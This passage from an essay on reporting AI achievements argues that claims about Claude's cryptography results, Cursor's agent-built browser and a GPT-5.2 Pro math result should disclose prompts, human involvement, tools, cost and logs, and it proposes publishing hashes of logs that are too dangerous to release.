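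Anthropic's headline about the curves used in the ECDSA signature standard mentions only Claude, so readers may assume that nobody helped, though Anthropic doesn't claim this in the headline. The answer itself is easy to check because, as Owen notes, Anthropic published a short program that regenerates the seeds.

The accounts by Valsorda and Antipov leave out the full prompt, the number of earlier runs, whether Claude had web access, and what the ten employees did. Two reruns would address the main doubts. In one, Claude would receive only the five seeds in the bounty, without the binary-curve seeds whose zeros pointed to the generator. In the other, it would have no web access. Success in both would show that neither the binary-curve seeds nor web access was necessary, provided Claude had not learned the answer in training.

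Accounts of Cursor's browser differ even on basic figures. Wilson Lin described hundreds of agents and more than a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, gives thousands of agents and about 1.6 million lines. *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* reports three million lines, and quotes an outside expert, Medhurst, who said two other browser engines do much more with about a million lines each. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of what the agents achieved. It would be more useful to know the cost, the instructions people gave during the week and how much of the work the libraries did.

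Those instructions matter because some people treat long autonomous work as a sign of intelligence. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that an AI system's ability to complete a long task autonomously is a very good indicator of how intelligent and general it is. Applying that indicator requires knowing how much people steered the system.

Critics' corrections also need checking. On a forum, nindalf listed three of the browser's libraries and concluded that the project was "just servo" with extra steps, overlooking the large amount of code the agents wrote. In a discussion started by embedding-shape, another commenter proposed replacing the chief executive's claim with a longer one about agents that had worked "for weeks" on code that "does not work (yet)". This wording was more candid about the state of the code but overstated the duration, since Lin's run lasted less than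 a week.

A claim about problem 728 has to mention the clarified version of the problem, as Ding's description of the result does. Even with accurate wording, readers would need the exact prompts, the number of attempts, the tools GPT-5.2 Pro could use, the cost, and a description of the literature search.

### Trade secrets and dangerous methods

Most of the nine facts have little commercial value, although some developers will object that full disclosure would expose trade secrets. A rival learns almost nothing from the number of human messages or the name of the person who checked the answer.

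Prompts, scaffolds and logs are more sensitive. For logs, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing confidential passages or giving independent evaluators restricted access. An evaluator with restricted access could confirm a claim without publishing the log. Whoever removes passages has to leave some trace of every human message, or readers can no longer confirm from the log that nobody stepped in.

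Safety is a better reason for secrecy than commercial interest. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, creator of the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, said he had seen an unreleased paper with a major code-breaking result, which appeared to have come entirely from prompting Claude. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, early signs of the findings included vague social media posts by employees and claims by researchers who had seen the findings.

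Withholding a dangerous attack is sensible, but it left outsiders unable to check what Kobeissi said about Claude's part. "Entirely from prompting" could mean one short instruction or a thousand detailed ones. Anthropic could have said how many messages there were and whether any contained cryptographic ideas, without describing the attack.

Some facts about a run can still help attackers. If they learn that it cost little, for instance, they know the attack is feasible, much as the rumour about Navier–Stokes encouraged OpenAI to begin its search. A developer could share such figures only with a trusted examiner.

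If a log is too dangerous to release immediately, the developer can publish a hash of the complete log now and release the log once the danger has passed. Anyone can then hash the released file to confirm that it hasn't changed since the announcement. This would not prove that the log was complete or that there were no other runs.

### What fits in a headline

A headline is too short to include nine facts, but it can still be consistent with them. The ten-word title of Fike (2026), *Anthropic Used Claude to Discover a New Cryptographic Attack Method*, credits both the company and the model. Anthropic did much the same in July, when it wrote that its researchers had discovered the attacks on HAWK and AES "using Claude Mythos Preview".

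The Hacker News (2026) filed its story about those attacks under the words "claude ai just cracked post quantum". "Post quantum" refers to cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the more carefully worded text, Claude "helped derive" the attack on HAWK, the published code works only against a smaller version of the scheme, and no system in use is affected.

Accurate headlines don't have to be longer. "AI agents write most of a web browser" has as many words as "AI agents build a web browser from scratch". The other facts can go in the first paragraph or in a linked record. If only one fits, it should be the one most likely to change a reader's mind, such as the libraries in Cursor's browser or the follow-up prompt for problem 728.
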